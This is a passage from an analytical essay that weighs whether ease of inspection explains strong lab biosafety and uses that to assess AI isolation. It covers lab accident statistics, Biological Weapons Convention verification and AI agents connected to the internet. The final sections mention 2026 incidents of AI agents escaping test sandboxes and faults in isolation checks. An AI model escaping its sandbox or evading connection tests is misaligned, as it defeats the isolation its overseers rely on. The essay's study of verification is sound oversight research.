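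The Canadian figures are also weak evidence about BSL-4, because only two of the 1,052 licences active in 2024 covered the most dangerous group of pathogens, while 975 covered moderately dangerous ones. "Equipment" includes any apparatus that failed or didn't suit the task, so a cracked centrifuge tube may count alongside a failed exhaust fan. American figures don't help, because the Federal Select Agent Program lists equipment failure as one possible cause of a release but doesn't publish how many releases it caused.

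Cases where laboratories failed to kill all the pathogens in a sample support the hypothesis better. A sample with a few surviving spores looks the same as a sterile one, and for years such failures were almost as hard to spot in the regulator's records. GAO's *High-Containment Laboratories* (2016) reports that the regulator's forms didn't ask laboratories to identify them, which is partly why GAO's own search more than doubled the number of known cases.

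We would expect this if faults last longer where nobody can easily demonstrate them, although inspection alone wouldn't have given Dugway the science it lacked.

Laboratories can sometimes test the effects of a human mistake. After a dropped glass dish infected people at Detrick with tularemia, the safety staff dropped 20 glass dishes of a harmless bacterium and detected it in air samplers 70 feet away. Plastic dishes released less, so Detrick switched to plastic. People still dropped dishes, but how much escaped depended partly on the material, which an inspector can check.

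### Countries with strong and weak oversight

The available figures are almost useless for comparing countries, which should be the most direct test. Canada recorded 67.5 exposures per 1,000 licences in 2024. In the same year, registered American laboratories reported 83 releases across 230 organisations, or 361 per 1,000 organisations. Taken at face value, these rates would mean that the United States, which inspects its registered laboratories regularly, is more than five times as dangerous as Canada.

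The American and Canadian rates measure different things. The American rate covers only select agents but counts every release from a laboratory's primary barriers, including some that posed little or no risk. The Canadian rate covers a much wider range of pathogens but counts only confirmed exposures. A single American registration may also cover a large university with many laboratories. Tran and colleagues say that differences in what countries collect and publish limit such comparisons. Strict oversight can also make a country look worse, because its laboratories report accidents that laboratories elsewhere don't.

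National averages can be misleading. In Canada from 2016 to 2023, government public-health laboratories averaged about 165 exposures a year per 1,000 licences, while private companies averaged fewer than 12, even though both work under the same law and report to the same regulator. Companies may do safer work or report fewer of their accidents. Either way, a fair comparison between two countries would have to match laboratories by the work they do, and nobody has published one.

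The American program routinely inspects registered laboratories but not unregistered ones. In 2024, releases at unregistered laboratories led to medical follow-up for 876 people, compared with 69 at registered laboratories. Inspection probably isn't the main reason for the difference, because unregistered laboratories often handle samples before anyone knows what is in them.

Individual accidents don't show how the effects of strong and weak oversight differ either. After the 2003 SARS epidemic, the virus infected workers in laboratories in Singapore, Taiwan and mainland China. *Biorisk Management in High-Containment Laboratories* counts six escapes, four of them from a single Chinese BSL-3 laboratory and one from a BSL-4 laboratory in Taiwan. Singapore and China both passed stricter laws within about two years. Because the accidents helped bring about stricter oversight, it is hard to tell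 how oversight affects accidents.

One old comparison counts mildly against the hypothesis. In 1960 G. Briggs Phillips, a Detrick safety specialist, reported on visits to 111 laboratories in 18 countries and judged practice abroad to be below American standards. The United States had no compulsory national inspection then, so such inspection can't explain its lead. Phillips was an American judging by American standards, but he did visit the laboratories, and most later international comparisons were made without visits.

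### Walls and purposes in arms control

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans biological agents that have no peaceful justification. An inspector can confirm that a laboratory's filters work, but the same filters would protect people making a vaccine or a weapon. Camp Detrick, for example, was built for biological warfare and had some of the best containment in the world.

Governments spent six and a half years negotiating a protocol that would have added declarations and visits to the Biological Weapons Convention. The talks collapsed in the summer of 2001 after the United States rejected the draft (Whitehair and Brugger, *BWC Protocol Talks in Geneva Collapse Following U.S. Rejection*). Donald Mahley, the American negotiator, explained the rejection in a speech, arguing that even the most intrusive visits physically possible wouldn't yield "useful, accurate, or complete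 information" (International Information Programs, *U.S. Says Biological Weapons Protocol Would Not Achieve its Objectives*, 2001).

Mahley contrasted biology with chemistry. Companies make the main ingredients of chemical weapons in a limited number of plants, which need recognisable equipment because the chemicals are toxic and corrosive. An undeclared plant would itself look suspicious. However, almost any sizeable biological facility could switch to weapons work. The United States alone had thousands of relevant sites, possibly tens of thousands, and the list kept changing.

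Under the draft, countries would have declared only some of their sites, and inspectors would have visited only some of those. As an illustration, suppose that a tenth of relevant sites are on the list and inspectors visit a tenth of the list each year. The chance that they visit a particular site is

0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01,

or 1%. If inspectors at a weapons site would recognise its purpose one time in five, the yearly chance of catching it falls to 0.2%. A government planning a secret program could also keep it off the list. By the reasoning about filters and fines, a cheat would have little to fear.

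The failed protocol supports the hypothesis, but less clearly than Mahley's argument suggests. He also objected that visits could expose trade secrets and American biodefence research, which are reasons to refuse inspection even where it works. Other governments were pressing for an end to export controls, and some analysts believe the talks would have stalled even without the American decision. Nobody can tell from this one case how much the difficulty of inspecting a purpose contributed to the failure.

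The convention's own history is more informative. The ban has remained in force for more than 50 years without inspectors, so a rule can survive formally even when nobody can readily show a breach. But the Soviet Union joined the convention and then secretly ran an enormous weapons program for years. It gained by pretending to comply, as the hypothesis would lead us to expect when outsiders can't check.

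Khotcholava (2026) argues in *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention to address the biothreat spectrum* that new measures must cover threats to agriculture and materials, as well as risks that AI makes worse. Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) warns that the convention's future depends on keeping pace with biology. A broader scope may be necessary, but it would add to the places inspectors might have to visit.

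### Other reasons containment might last

Laboratory workers have a personal reason to want containment, because they are usually the first to fall ill. At wartime Detrick, between 27% and 44% of the people in the main brucella laboratory developed the disease, after an average of about seven months. One patient suffered lasting brain damage. The wives of two workers later caught infections linked to the site. But laboratory workers didn't control the budget or the schedule, and their personal risk didn't guarantee them protection. Wedum complained that supervisors passively resisted safety measures and that the site had too few engineers to install known safety devices.

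Law is a second possible explanation. It matters today, since working with a select agent without registration is illegal in the United States. But Detrick's cabinets came long before such laws. The Congressional Research Service notes that federal biosafety policy generally doesn't cover privately funded research, and that lawmakers and agencies wrote many of the rules in response to specific events. Law also depends partly on inspectability, because a court can't easily punish a breach that nobody can prove. Evidence that law works is therefore often evidence that inspectability helps too.

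Pathogens also have little commercial use outside a laboratory, so containment rarely keeps a company from selling its products. Researchers who want a live select agent usually want it in another registered laboratory, and American laboratories completed 188 such transfers in 2024. When researchers want material that can leave containment, they mostly want killed samples. Dugway's live anthrax got out in samples that were supposed to have been killed.

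Detrick's early success is evidence against law and outside inspection as the original cause, whereas the risk to workers and the lack of outside demand were both present from the start. Personal risk wasn't enough by itself, because workers in Detrick's poorly equipped buildings were in danger too. Pirbright's staff had much less to fear from the virus they handled, because foot-and-mouth disease rarely harms people. The law applied there, and an inspector could have examined the drains, but the fault remained for years. It might have been repaired sooner if the virus had endangered staff, although one site can't prove this.

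A stronger test would change inspection and hold everything else constant. The pandemic came fairly close to this, because in 2021 the Federal Select Agent Program carried out about half its inspections entirely remotely, while the law and the danger from the microbes stayed much the same. If in-person inspections make laboratories safer, registered laboratories should have had more accidents per hour of work during the pandemic. But the program publishes counts of releases and not hours worked, and the pandemic changed how much work laboratories did, so the accident rate can't be worked out from its annual reports.

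### Why developers connected AI models to the internet

AI developers abandoned isolation because a connected model was more useful, not because nobody could verify the isolation. They connected their models openly and advertised the connection.

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 without internet access, so it couldn't look up anything that happened after its training data ended. In February 2023 Microsoft launched a chatbot that searched the web. In March OpenAI announced plugins that let ChatGPT browse current web pages and use other companies' services. Anthropic added web search to Claude in 2025. By then developers were also selling agents that could book, buy and write software for their users, none of which an isolated model can do alone.

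Researchers had noticed the risk before any of these products appeared. In 2021 an OpenAI team trained WebGPT, a model that answered questions by searching the web. The team noted that even following links could have side effects. They judged the model too weak to exploit these dangerously, but warned that more capable models would pose a greater risk. The first ChatGPT browser could fetch pages but not submit forms. Later agents could do both, because tasks such as booking travel require filling in forms.

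If a government had required consumer chatbots to stay offline, an inspector could have caught most violations in a minute by asking each chatbot for that morning's news. No such rule existed, and developers who kept their chatbots offline would have lost customers to any rival that offered a connection.

A defender of the hypothesis could answer that better verification might have made possible an agreement in which each developer kept its most capable models offline because it could confirm that the others were doing the same. This may become important for models that companies use only internally, since outsiders can't test whether those models are online by asking them for the news. It is a weak explanation of what happened in 2023, because no agreement to stay offline was under discussion and no negotiation failed over how to verify one.

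Under the rival explanations, a connected AI model is nearly the opposite of a pathogen, because most of its commercial value depends on contact with the outside world. A rule that kept all AI systems isolated would have removed much of what customers pay for, even with good instruments for checking isolation.

### Whether it explains why the remaining isolation is badly kept

Developers still isolate some systems on purpose, especially during cybersecurity tests and some kinds of training. Verification may matter much more for these systems. Customers notice immediately if a chatbot can't search the web, but they can't tell whether a past test environment was connected to the internet. A company that spends a month improving its isolation gets little credit for it, and a competitor can make the same claim of no internet access without doing the work. Filter scans and spore tests reduce this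 problem for laboratories.

The incidents of 2026 partly fit this reply. Developers tightened their checks after the attacks became public, which suggests they had felt too little pressure before.

But a simple connection test would have exposed the fault at Irregular, and nobody insisted on one, although both Irregular and Anthropic had the access or the bargaining power to arrange it. The difficulty of verification better explains the fault in OpenAI's package service, which such a test would probably have missed.

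Laboratories have had the same two problems. At Pirbright, somebody needed to insist that the drains be repaired, and at Dugway, the laboratory needed a better test for its samples. Making AI isolation easier to inspect would help with faults like the one in the package service, but requiring somebody to run the existing test would help more with faults like Irregular's.

Comparing laboratories with AI companies can't show how much inspectability alone matters, because every rival explanation is also a reason to expect weaker isolation in AI. An engineer whose agent escapes doesn't catch a disease from it, the main AI laws don't require routine sandbox tests, and an outside connection is often worth money.

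A developer or regulator could separate the causes by changing one at a time. For example, a developer that uses several outside testing companies could randomly choose half of them for unannounced connection tests, without changing their contracts or work. After six months, it could run the same tests at all of them and compare how many environments were open in each group. If the companies that had expected surprise tests had far fewer open environments, that would be better evidence for the hypothesis than anything in the history of biosafety.
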